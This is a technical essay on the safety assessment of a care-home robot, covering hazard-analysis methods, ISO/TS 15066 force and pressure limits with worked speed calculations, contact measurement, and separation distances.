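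Obi and colleagues' system, SafeGate, uses a language model to look for hazards and fixed logic to decide what to do about them. In testing, it approved none of the 100 unsafe commands and 93% of the safe ones, but it asked for clarification on only 28% of those labelled ambiguous. When it detects a hazard that has no handwritten template, it asks the user to create one, so in the care home a care worker would have to do hazard analysis during lunch.

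Limits on physical effects miss dangers that involve little force or heat, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. Engineers can guard against some of these dangers with physical limits. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model first decides whether to refuse a task. If the hazard is preventable, the model sets a spatial restriction, such as keeping a container of liquid out of the space above a laptop. The model works from a single image taken at the start, so it does not protect a laptop that someone puts down later.

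The manufacturer will probably have to combine these approaches. It could cap force and speed for every task, allow hot liquids only under a locked lid, and let the robot serve food only to residents whose diet record it has checked. An assessor can test each of these limits, and together they exclude enough actions to give the legal rule on defined tasks some meaning.

### Physical and contextual hazards

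Some of those limits concern movement and others concern what the robot is handling and for whom. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, offer a taxonomy that helps to separate them. It has three parts:

- *Contextual hazards*, where safety depends on the wider situation as well as on the robot's own physical state.
- *Misalignment*, where the robot goes against people's values although the user meant well. A robot told to fetch a bag of crisps might grip it so hard that it crushes them.
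- *Adversarial actors*, who misuse the robot or attack its software. They range from a user who tests whether it will obey a slightly unsafe request to someone who uses it as a weapon.

Sinha and colleagues divide contextual hazards into physical and semantic ones. Physical safety means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states, such as an arm pressing too hard on a person. Engineers can define that set mathematically, so they have developed strong methods for staying out of it. Semantic safety depends on what things mean. A robot shouldn't hand a whole blueberry to a one-year-old or leave a blanket on a space heater, but you can't tell why from the objects' shapes and positions. Here, "contextual hazard" means only the semantic kind, and collisions count as physical hazards.

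There is no sharp line between the two kinds. Sinha and colleagues place them on a spectrum according to how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to appear. A collision causes harm at once, while the blanket may take an hour to catch fire. They consider it infeasible to list all the semantic constraints, which seems right for the world at large. But a care home already keeps records of allergies and swallowing problems, so a robot that can reliably identify the resident can look up some of the most serious contextual hazards instead of inferring them. Benchmarks of hazard recognition matter more for hazards that nobody has recorded.

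### The lamp and the pitcher

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard that could get past all four types of limit. Someone asks a household robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot plans a path on which its arm touches only the lamp, follows it exactly, and pulls the pitcher onto the floor.

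Almost any skill list would include moving an object, lamps and pitchers are ordinary household objects, and few people would think of banning cords. A force limit probably wouldn't help either. If the full pitcher weighs 1.5 kg and the coefficient of friction between it and the table is 0.3, it starts to slide at a pull of about 4.4 newtons, the weight of a 450-gram object. A robot that stopped whenever it met that much resistance would struggle to open a drawer.

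This hazard is somewhere in the middle of Sinha and colleagues' spectrum. The fall is simple mechanics, so predicting it doesn't require knowing what a pitcher is for, but the robot has to detect that two objects it would normally treat separately are connected.

An investigator would have to find out which part of the robot failed. If the robot never detected that the cord was around the handle, its perception failed. If it detected this and pulled anyway, it failed to predict the effect, turn that prediction into a limit on the movement, or enforce the limit. If the robot can't see how the cord runs, Tsai and colleagues want it to look from another angle or ask the user before it moves the lamp.

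They also suggest a paired test that an assessor could adopt fairly cheaply. The tester keeps the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same, and changes only whether the cord can pull the pitcher. A robot that moves the lamp in the same way both times has either missed the connection or ignored it. The test is harmless if the pitcher is plastic.

Tsai and colleagues base their position paper on thought experiments, but they cite some physical evidence for the underlying worry. A system called CORE infers safety rules from camera images and enforces boundaries around dangerous areas. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

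### Two million combinations

Trying every situation is impractical for single requests and even less realistic for hazards like the caught cord. With 50 actions, 200 objects, 10 kinds of person and 20 places, there are 2 million combinations, even if each object is treated as if it were alone. The lamp was dangerous because of a second object, and if any one of the other 199 objects might be beside the first, the total rises to 398 million. The order of requests matters too, and two requests in a row, each drawn from the original 2 million, make 4 trillion sequences. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that wipes up paint with a cloth, gets interrupted while rinsing it, and is later asked to wipe a pale chair. The cloth may still have paint on it, even if the folded outside looks clean.

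Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values at least once. That would take at least 10,000 tests here, since each of the 50 actions must be paired with each of the 200 objects. At ten minutes a test, one robot could finish in about ten weeks. But covering every pair doesn't guarantee finding a hazard that requires more than two factors at once. The soup may scald someone only if the liquid is hot, the pot is open, the robot stops suddenly and a person is within reach.

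### How ARGOS derives hazards from an instruction

Engineers can also reduce the amount of analysis by reasoning about properties that objects share. Soup, tea and gravy are all hot liquids that slosh, so much of the analysis of one applies to the others. In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses this idea to identify hazards from an instruction and write safety requirements for them. In their main example, a robot has to deliver hot soup while a child is playing.

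A parser splits the instruction into units such as "child" and "delivery". The system compares the meaning of each unit with entries in a rule base written by experts, and keeps the entries with a similarity score above 0.7. The entry for a child specifies a height of 80 to 120 centimetres, hands less than 6 centimetres wide, and a sideways acceleration that can exceed 2 m/s² within 0.3 seconds. The entry for delivery requires the gripper to reach the recipient precisely and let go as they take hold.

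A language model then receives the original scene, the properties of up to three factors, and a specification of the robot's sensors and motors. For a pair of factors, the model is prompted to describe an accident that could not happen if either were absent. For the child and the delivery, it described the child darting sideways, the robot making an emergency stop, and the soup spilling and scalding the child.

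In the second stage, the system retrieves passages from safety standards such as ISO 13482 that cover similar hazards, and adds the robot's physical limits. The model must check whether the usual remedy would cause harm, as the emergency stop does here. The resulting requirement is that the robot must keep its deceleration below a safe value when it is carrying something hot and might hit someone.

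An engineer working from a generic list of robot hazards could easily miss this requirement. But someone still has to work out the safe value and decide what the robot should do if braking that gently means hitting the child.

Chen and colleagues started with 48 scenes, which the system expanded into 365 hazard scenarios. They compared the system with two simpler methods that used the same language model: a plain prompt, and one that told the model to reason through the physics step by step. Three people with backgrounds in safety-critical systems and another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored a sample of 108 scenarios from 1 to 10 without being told which method had produced each one.

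| What they scored | Scored by | ARGOS | Step-by-step prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical realism | People | 7.94 | 7.34 | 6.97 |
| | AI | 9.46 | 8.84 | 8.88 |
| Finding rare risks | People | 7.26 | 5.29 | 6.43 |
| | AI | 8.56 | 6.66 | 6.24 |
| Usefulness for writing requirements | People | 7.34 | 5.46 | 6.49 |
| | AI | 8.91 | 7.45 | 7.21 |

ARGOS did best on every measure. In the human scores, it led the plain prompt by only about 0.8 to 1 point, while individual scores typically varied by two points or more. The human reviewers rated the step-by-step prompt worse than the plain one at finding rare risks and complained that it was repetitive. For a delivery of hot water, it produced six versions of the same slipping accident.

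The evidence for the requirements is weaker, because only the AI judge scored them, and it had rated the scenarios about 1.5 points higher than people did. The full system averaged 7.97, compared with 7.38 for a plain prompt. It scored 7.85 without the safety standards and 7.28 with the standards but no physical properties. Most of the improvement over the plain prompt therefore seems to come from the rule base, and little of it from the text of ISO 13482.

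An example from Chen and colleagues shows why an engineer should read the output. A robot has to handle a rose near a balloon. The plain prompt led to a speed limit of 0.1 metres per second, which wouldn't stop a thorn from popping the balloon. ARGOS retrieved the fact that roses have thorns and limited the gripper's force instead. That is better reasoning, but a thorn can pop a balloon with little force.

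### Can anyone show that a list of hazards is complete?

These scores don't measure how many hazards ARGOS missed, because the reviewers rated the scenarios it produced and had no independent list of hazards to compare them with. The prompt also forbids the model to introduce any object, state or event that the original scene doesn't mention, unless the task requires it. This stops the model from inventing far-fetched accidents, but given only "move the desk lamp", it wouldn't be allowed to add the pitcher. Chen and colleagues present ARGOS as an assistant to human experts, not a replacement for them.

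Experts also miss hazards. In the hospital study *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, teams of health professionals listed what could go wrong in the use of two antibiotics. They left out missed doses, the failure staff reported most often in the hospital trust's incident database. An assessor could test a hazard list by withholding a set of real incident reports from the people who write it, then checking how many of the incidents the list anticipated. Few such reports exist so far for household robots, but care homes probably have many about household accidents such as spilled soup.

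Some methods are complete in a limited sense. In *systems-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, analysts take each command that a controller can give and ask what happens if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool, described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, that creates an empty slot for every such question and has a language model fill it in, so an assessor can confirm that no slot is empty.

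The contents of the slots depend on the model that fills them. Tetteh and colleagues used five language models to analyze the same three systems: a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe commands per system. Some of the 183 may be trivial, but the shorter lists probably left out real dangers, and nothing shows that the longest list was complete. The method is still useful because, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues, it leaves a trail that engineers can follow when they update the analysis.

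So nobody can show that the list is complete, but a manufacturer can estimate how much it is missing. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing like a search for new species, uses a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking. If *n* observations include *f*₁ types that appeared exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of a new type is about

*f*₁ / *n*

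Suppose a care home logs 2,000 requests during a trial and engineers sort them by the hazards involved. If 30 types of hazard appear just once, the estimated chance that the next request involves a new type is 30/2,000, or 1.5%. A robot that gets 100 requests a day would at first meet one or two new types of hazard a day, which is a good reason not to end the trial yet. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that a machine-learning system has met too rarely to handle reliably.

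The estimate assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, but staff who come to trust a robot will probably ask more of it. The estimate also counts only hazards that the engineers recognised in the log, and gives a deadly hazard the same weight as a trivial one. An assessor should treat a high estimate as a warning, but a low one as only fairly weak reassurance.

### The soup request

*Physical AI* recommends recording, for each hazard, who or what it affects, what triggers it, what the robot could observe and how severe the harm could be. The table lists most of these details for the care worker's request to take the open pot to the resident by the window.

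| Hazard | What triggers it | What the robot could observe | Kind | Does a force or speed limit address it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scald | Soup slops over the rim onto someone | Temperature, fill level, tilt of the pot | Both | Partly. Gentle movement spills less, but the soup is just as hot |
| Collision | A resident steps or wheels into the robot's path | Distance to the person, contact force | Physical | Yes, for the impact itself |
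| Spill on the floor | Soup drips, and someone slips on it later | A drop in the pot's weight, a wet patch | Both | Partly. It makes a spill less likely but doesn't help once the floor is wet |
| Wrong resident | The robot mistakes the person, or the intended person can't safely swallow soup | Identity, diet record | Contextual | No |
| Interruption while holding the pot | A new request, an alarm or a low battery | The load in the gripper | Both | No. Stopping leaves the robot holding a hot pot |

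For a frail resident, several of these could be fatal. The precautions can also conflict. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, tested sudden stops with a robot arm carrying an open container of water. An ordinary hard stop took 0.72 seconds and tilted the water's surface by 26.4 degrees. A stop designed to limit sloshing reduced the tilt to 5.0 degrees but took 0.99 seconds. The arm was moving at about half a metre per second, so the gentler stop would add roughly seven centimetres of travel, assuming even braking. That could be enough to hit someone, unless the robot starts braking while it can still stop safely.

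Interruptions need a different kind of rule. If a new task arrives while the robot is holding a hot drink, Tsai and colleagues want it to secure the drink first. The same applies if the robot decides halfway across the room that it should have refused the request, because it still has to put the drink down safely.

Since engineers are supposed to change the design before they add protective devices, the manufacturer should start with a locking lid. It would prevent most scalds and spills, allow the robot to brake hard for a resident who steps out, and make an interruption much less dangerous. The robot would only have to check that the lid is locked before it lifts the pot, which is far easier than predicting how soup will move. But a lid wouldn't protect a resident who can't safely swallow soup. For that, the robot has to identify the person sitting by the window, check what they can eat,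 and ask staff if it can't confirm either.

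## Limiting force, pressure and speed in contact with people

A locked lid prevents the soup from spilling, but the robot can still hit someone on its way to the window. The usual protection against harmful collisions is *power and force limiting*, designing and controlling a robot so that the force and pressure of any contact with a person stay below set limits.

The contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO carried them unchanged into the 2025 edition of its industrial-robot standard, ISO 10218-2, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide to applying the limits, explicitly excludes household and service robots. An assessor in a care home would probably still start from these limits but would have to justify applying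 them to residents.

### Bumps, clamping and edges

The specification separates two kinds of contact. In a *transient* contact, the robot bumps into someone who can move away, and the force rises and falls within half a second. In a *quasi-static* contact, the robot traps part of the body against something, such as a hand against a table, and the force continues. People tolerate a bump better than clamping, so for most of the body the transient limit is twice the quasi-static limit.

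Force and pressure have separate limits, and the robot has to meet both. Pressure is force divided by the area of contact, so it matters most for edges and corners. A padded arm puts little pressure on the skin, but it can still overload deeper tissue or knock somebody over, so force needs its own limit. On the breastbone, the clamping limits are 120 N/cm² and 140 N. Pressure is the stricter limit when the contact area is less than about 1.2 cm². A tray corner with a contact area of 0.2 cm² reaches the pressure limit at only 24 N.

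The table gives DGUV's limits for six body regions, along with the stiffness and mass that the specification assigns to each region. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the stiffness and mass values.

| Body region | Clamping force (N) | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Limit for brief contact | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
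|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | None given | 150 | 4.4 |
| Face | 65 | 110 | None given | 75 | 4.4 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | Double | 25 | 40 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | Double | 10 | 40 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | Double | 75 | 0.6 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 210–220 | Double | 60 | 75 |

The effective mass is the portion of the body's mass that is involved in the collision. It is small for a hand, which moves away easily. For the lower leg it is the mass of the whole body, because someone who is standing can't pull the leg back.

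DGUV wants designers to exclude contact with the head, and says the eyes and larynx "must under no circumstances become a point of contact". ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact with moving machine parts in general, sets limits only for the body up to the shoulders. In a factory, an engineer can often keep a robot's arm below a standing worker's head, but this is much harder when the robot puts bowls on tables in front of seated people.

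### The volunteers behind the limits

The pressure limits are based on a study in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the level below which even minor injuries should not occur.

*Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) reports later experiments that measured both quantities on more than 100 volunteers. For clamping, a supervisor turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against the volunteer's body until the volunteer felt slight pain and moved a switch, which made the rod recoil. For bumps, a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kilograms struck the volunteer a little faster each time until they said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so they wouldn't tense up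 before the blow.

Pain thresholds varied widely between people. On the breastbone, blunt clamping began to hurt at forces from 10 to 158 newtons. Both research groups set the limit at the third quartile, the value at or below which pain had already begun in three quarters of the measurements. A robot that stays just within such a limit would therefore still hurt most people slightly. The justification is that pain normally starts well before injury.

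That is a reasonable margin for a healthy worker, but the studies provide little evidence about care home residents. Behrens and Pliske rejected anyone above working age, and doctors turned away volunteers whose health might put them at risk. The groups' average ages were between 36 and 42. The data cover no children or frail people. They also leave out the eyes, and the doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscles because pressure there might make someone faint. A resident with thin skin, brittle bones or reduced sensation might be injured by contact that barely hurts a 40-year-old. An unsteady resident could also fall after a push within every limit.

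Even for healthy adults, the current force limits seem too high for the trunk and too low for the palm, based on the new measurements. Behrens and Pliske propose 90 newtons for clamping the breastbone and 110 for bumping it, where the specification allows 140 and 280 for the chest. For the palm of the dominant hand, they propose 190 and 480 newtons, which is more than the specification allows. The rule that people tolerate twice as much force in a bump as in clamping also fails for the breastbone, where the ratio was about 1.2.

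The pressures are in dispute too. Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz clamping test with the same kind of device and got 70 N/cm² for both the breastbone and the palm, compared with 120 and 260 in the Mainz study. They don't believe the Mainz values represent real pain thresholds. Their comparison group had only 11 people, but the forces in the two studies agreed fairly well, so the difference in pressure probably comes from how the researchers measured or analysed it. ISO still kept the old values in 2025.

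### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot can't measure the force of a collision before it happens, so engineers convert the force limit into a maximum speed. They model the collision as two masses, the robot and the body part, with a spring between them to represent the flesh.

The specification estimates the robot's effective mass, *m_R*, as half its moving mass *M* plus its payload *m_L*, which includes the tool and whatever it holds:

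*m_R* = *M*/2 + *m_L*

It then combines this with the effective mass of the body part, *m_H*, into a *reduced mass* μ:

μ = 1 / (1/*m_R* + 1/*m_H*)

When the robot hits someone at speed *v*, the flesh compresses until robot and body part move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so some of the robot's energy remains as motion. The rest, ½μ*v*², goes into the spring. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within its limit:

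½μ*v*² = *F*²/2*k*, so *v* = *F*/√(μ*k*)

Zanella and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter whether the body then springs back, because the peak force has already passed.

Suppose the care-home robot has parked its base, its moving parts weigh 20 kilograms, and it hits someone in the chest while carrying 2 kilograms. Its effective mass is 10 + 2 = 12 kilograms and the chest's is 40 kilograms, so the reduced mass is about 9.2 kilograms. The chest's stiffness is 25 N/mm, or 25,000 newtons per metre, and the limit for brief contact is 280 newtons. The permitted speed is then 280/√(9.2 × 25,000), or about 0.58 metres per second.

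If the care worker asks for a 10-kilogram pot instead, the same robot's effective mass rises to 20 kilograms and its permitted speed falls to about 0.48 metres per second. At the previously acceptable 0.58 metres per second, it would hit the chest with about 336 newtons, 20% over the limit.

The body part and its surroundings make a bigger difference. If the person can't recoil, the body behaves as if its mass were infinite, and μ becomes *m_R*. Zanella and colleagues recommend using *m_R*, with the clamping limit, wherever the robot might trap someone. A resident whose back is against a chair is close to that situation.

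| Contact | Force limit used | Speed with 2 kg | Speed with 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 1.35 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 0.58 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| Chest, against a chair back | 140 N | 0.26 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Hand, against a table | 140 N | 0.15 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
| Face, against a headrest | 65 N | 0.07 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

At 0.07 metres per second, the arm takes 14 seconds to travel a metre. A manufacturer that wants one speed for every situation has to accept roughly that speed unless it can show that the robot can't trap a hand or touch a face. Permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so an assessor who halves the force limits for frail residents also halves every speed in the table. Adopting Behrens and Pliske's limit of 110 newtons for a bump to the breastbone would cut the permitted speed for that contact from 0.58 to about 0.23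 metres per second.

### Problems with the formula

The mass estimate is crude because an arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the impact. Zanella and colleagues warn that the half-mass rule is too cautious in some postures and not cautious enough in others. An engineer can check a conventional robot's postures because it repeats the same few, but this is harder with a learned policy, which may reach for the same bowl in a different way each time.

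The formula also becomes lenient with very heavy robots. If a 100-kilogram base is rolling along with the arms, the speed limit for contact with a free chest is 0.36 metres per second. The limit never falls below 0.28 metres per second, however heavy the robot gets, because beyond a certain point the robot pushes the person away instead of compressing the chest further. The model doesn't cover falls, but a frail resident may fall over when pushed.

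Assessors can even disagree about which limit applies. In their paper *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that the specification defines its two kinds of contact inconsistently. In some places the distinction depends only on whether the person can move away, and in others it also depends on how long the contact lasts. Many robots now back off as soon as they detect a collision, so a hand may be trapped against a table for only a fraction of a second. One published interpretation therefore counts this as brief contact. If an engineer also uses the mass of a free hand, the example robot could move at 1.35 metres per second. At that speed, the force on a trapped hand would be about 1,280 newtons, according to the spring model. If the engineer instead treats the hand as immovable, with the same 280-newton limit, the permitted speed is 0.30 metres per second. The 2025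 edition probably hasn't settled the matter, since ISO carried the methods over unchanged.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a simpler rule in the near-final draft of ISO 10218-2, a mode that treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe if the robot has only blunt surfaces. The paper notes that heavy robots can exceed the force limits even at this speed. For the example robot, the modelled peak force on a trapped hand is 237 newtons with 2 kilograms in the gripper, which is within the 280-newton limit, but 306 newtons with 10 kilograms.

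### When the instruction chooses the tool

These results explain why an assessor can't certify a robot arm on its own as safe to touch. Zanella and colleagues note that under the 2025 standard a robot alone no longer counts as collaborative, and only an application can, meaning the robot together with its job. StandICT.eu, a European standards database, lists a US report on test methods with the warning that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box". DGUV counts the tools, workpieces and any surrounding equipment as part of the system, and wants new measurements after a change of program or parts.

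In a factory, engineers plan such changes and make them only occasionally. In the care home, someone can change both the task and the tool in one sentence by asking for soup and then sliced bread. Read literally, DGUV's advice would require new measurements before the robot slices the bread.

The manufacturer can avoid this by having the assessor test the worst case that the robot physically allows. For weight, this requires a fairly small loss of speed. A robot limited to 0.48 metres per second at all times is 17% slower with a light load, and only has to refuse objects over 10 kilograms. The alternative is to weigh each object and adjust the speed. The new ISO 10218-1 has a separate clause on payload setting (ISO, 2025), but in a factory an engineer can enter the weight of a known workpiece once. Weighing each new object would become part of a safety function, and DGUV expects safety functions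 for force-limited robots to reach performance level d.

Limiting a robot's speed does not make a knife safe. If the robot presses a blade against someone with 20 newtons over one square millimetre, the force is only a seventh of the limit for clamping the chest, but the pressure is 2,000 N/cm², almost 17 times the limit for the breastbone. To stay within the pressure limit, the robot could press with no more than 1.2 newtons, about the weight of a small apple. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that when Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots introduced the specification in 2016, she asked whether even a "wimpy" robot is acceptable if it is handling a knife. Kirschner and colleagues note that the specification covers only blunt contact and that, under it, designers should avoid sharp contact in all cases. The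 certificate for the care-home robot therefore has to exclude bare blades near people, and something other than the force limit has to enforce the exclusion.

One option is a gripper that can hold only a matching handle. The manufacturer would then supply the trays, pots and bowls, all with rounded edges, and the assessor could measure every one of them. The buyer would lose flexibility, but the robot couldn't pick up a knife left on the worktop, even if it failed to recognise the knife.

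Force limits don't prevent scalds. A draft of the service-robot standard by ISO (2024) has separate clauses for extreme temperatures, collisions, and instability while carrying loads.

A humanoid that falls on someone can far exceed the limits. If the centre of mass of a 60-kilogram robot drops by 80 centimetres, the robot releases about 470 joules. In the chest example, the formula allows the body to absorb about 1.6 joules. Even if the floor absorbs most of the energy, the rest could be far too much. A person underneath might then bear up to 590 newtons of the robot's weight, more than four times the chest's clamping limit.

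### Measuring a contact

Calculations give a starting point, but an assessor normally also measures the force and pressure of contact. The measuring device is a plate on a spring, with a rubber pad that imitates soft tissue, a sensor that records force, and a thin film on top that records pressure. The assessor fixes the device in place, programs the robot to hit it or trap it against a surface, and takes at least 1,000 readings a second. The peak has to stay below the limit for brief contact, and any force that persists has to stay below the limit for clamping. ISO (2023) has drafted a fuller description of these tests, including how to calibrate the sensors.

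DGUV lists a spring for each body region, but accepts the hard 75 N/mm spring for every region if the robot can't reach the head or neck. When the spring doesn't match the body region, the tester corrects the reading with a conversion table from IFA, the German institute for occupational safety.

Under DGUV's rules, limits on speed or force that aren't safety functions don't count in the measurement, so the tester has to switch them off or assume the worst case. Even if a policy has learned to move gently near people, the measurement can't rely on that, because nothing guarantees that the policy will do so next time. The robot does worse on the test, but the rule is especially useful for a learned policy because the result no longer depends on the instruction.

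Choosing where to measure is harder. DGUV says that measuring a few selected contacts can be enough if engineers have planned the robot's paths well, but a robot that works out its own paths doesn't meet that condition. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues recorded 2,250 collisions with three robot arms in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). They found that the direction of impact, the stop settings and the robot's own reaction all affected the force. In some cases a robot could move at up to four times the speed that the formula allows and still meet the limits. They conclude that on-site measurements are indispensable. For the care-home robot, the assessor could test the postures with the greatest effective mass, plus a random sample of those the policy uses.

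The instrument may also give misleading results. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) write in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that the specification's stiffness values came from the literature and that nobody had verified them on people. Using the volunteer data, they found that flesh is soft at first and then stiffens. Stiffness reached 233 N/mm at the forehead, compared with 150 in the specification, and less than 2 at the abdomen, compared with 10. For the breastbone, the new figure of about 26 N/mm is close to the old one, so the worked example still holds.

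Low readings are most worrying for the forehead. With the usual rubber pad fitted, the stiffest spring tested had an effective stiffness of only 74 N/mm. On the study's figures, an impact with enough energy to produce 130 newtons on a real forehead would register as less than 80 newtons on the device. This may not matter much in a factory, where robots are supposed to stay away from heads, but an assessor of a robot that serves seated people shouldn't trust an uncorrected reading.

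### Hardware that helps with every request

The most valuable hardware changes make any collision milder, and the simplest of these is a lighter arm. Halving the example robot's moving mass to 10 kilograms raises the permitted speed against a free chest from 0.58 to 0.73 metres per second. A lighter arm does not reduce the payload's mass, so the benefit shrinks as the robot carries more.

Padding can help more. Svarny and colleagues found that a commercial soft skin cut the force of brief impacts by about 40%. They extended the formula by adding the energy that the pad absorbs, which depends on its stiffness and how far it can compress. Padding raises the allowed speed most in the situations where the robot would otherwise have to move slowest. With their figures for one pad (3,000 newtons per metre and 16 millimetres), the example robot could move at 0.29 metres per second instead of 0.15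 where it might trap a hand, but only at 0.65 instead of 0.58 where it might hit a chest that is free to move back.

Springs or dampers in the joints absorb some of the energy of a blow, but they may make the arm harder to hold steady, which is a drawback when it is carrying liquid. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose software that has a similar effect by making the arm respond as if it were lighter. In simulations, it allowed higher speeds. Unlike a mechanical spring, the software protects people only while the computer is working, so an assessor would have to treat it as a safety function.

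Caps on torque and power limit how hard the robot can keep pushing. On one of the arms that Svarny and colleagues tested, the second-strictest preset limits the force at the tool to 120 newtons and the speed to 0.75 metres per second. That force is within the clamping limits for the chest and hands, but above those for the abdomen and face. Payload also complicates these caps, because an arm that can hold a 10-kilogram pot can press down with about 98 newtons when its gripper is empty, unless the controller accounts for the pot's absence.

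A touch-sensitive skin can detect a contact and trigger a stop. One of the three robots Svarny and colleagues tested, a 255-kilogram industrial arm with no collision sensing of its own, could be used near people only because of the skin. In clamping tests on the other two, they couldn't separate the skin's effect from that of the built-in collision detection. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes a humanoid whose skin also senses proximity and temperature. Its maker, the Italian company Generative Bionics, plans the first tests in a working shipyard for early 2027.

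Skin and padding cover the robot's arm, but a tray or pot it is carrying is in front of the gripper and will often hit a person first. The manufacturer would have to put soft rims on the trays and pots too, which is another reason to supply them with the robot.

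## Keeping distance from people and stopping safely

Contact limits don't help when the robot is carrying something that shouldn't touch anyone at any speed, such as a bread knife or an open pot of soup. The alternative is to stop the robot before anyone can reach it. In *speed and separation monitoring*, a sensor measures how far away people are, and a controller slows or stops the robot if they come too close. Clara Vu of Veo Robotics explains in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* that the method treats a moving robot as hazardous and a stationary one as safe. That works well for an arm bolted to a factory floor, but less well for a robot that has to balance or is holding hot soup.

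### The protective distance

The specification that contains the contact limits, ISO/TS 15066, also defines a *protective separation distance*. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes it as the shortest permissible distance between any person and any moving, hazardous part of the robot. It has to be long enough for the robot to stop in time even if the person keeps walking towards it:

*S_p* = *S_h* + *S_r* + *S_s* + *C* + *Z_d* + *Z_r*

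- *S_h* is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and brakes.
- *S_r* is how far the robot travels during the reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- *S_s* is how far the robot travels while braking.
- *C* is the intrusion allowance, the distance that a hand or foot can move into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- *Z_d* and *Z_r* are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

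Suppose the care-home robot is rolling at 1 metre per second and a care worker is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the specification assumes if no sensor measures the worker's speed. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. In that half-second, the care worker covers 0.8 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it brakes and 0.2 metres while braking, because its average speed during braking is half a metre per second. Adding a total of 0.2 metres for the last three terms gives a protective distance of 1.3 metres.

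A slow detector greatly increases the protective distance because the person and the robot both keep moving at full speed until the robot reacts. Another 0.2 seconds of reaction time adds 0.52 metres, for a total of about 1.8 metres. Braking gently to avoid spilling liquid also adds more distance when the person's movement is included. Hynninen and Kyrki's spill-free stop added only about 7 centimetres to the robot's travel, but it took 0.27 seconds longer, during which a person walking towards the robot would cover another 43 centimetres. The protective distance therefore grows by about half a metre.

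The intrusion allowance depends on the sensor. For light-beam systems, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives the formula 8(*d* − 14), where *d* is the sensor's detection capacity in millimetres. A sensor that can detect an object 30 millimetres wide therefore needs an allowance of about 13 centimetres.

Published separation distances for real arms vary widely. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 metres for a small UR3 arm moving at half a metre per second. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 metres for a UR10e arm, before adding the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty in the person's position. That figure looks too low. It combines a speed of 5 metres per second with a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres, but an arm that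 brakes evenly from that speed in that time travels 25 centimetres. With the longer stopping distance, the result is about 0.44 metres. An assessor should ask for stopping distances measured at the robot's top speed and with its heaviest load.

### A narrow kitchen

The controller can also use the formula the other way round, to work out how fast the robot may move at its current distance from a person. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does this to set a continuously changing speed limit. For a robot that brakes evenly, the limit is

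*v* = √(*v_h*² + (*aT_r*)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *aT_r* − *v_h*

where *S* is the current distance, *v_h* the person's speed, *a* the robot's deceleration and *T_r* its reaction time. Here *C* stands for all the allowances together. The table uses the figures from the example.

| Distance to the nearest person | Speed limit with 0.1 s reaction time | Speed limit with 0.3 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|
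| 1.3 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.59 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.72 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.52 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.30 m/s | Stopped |

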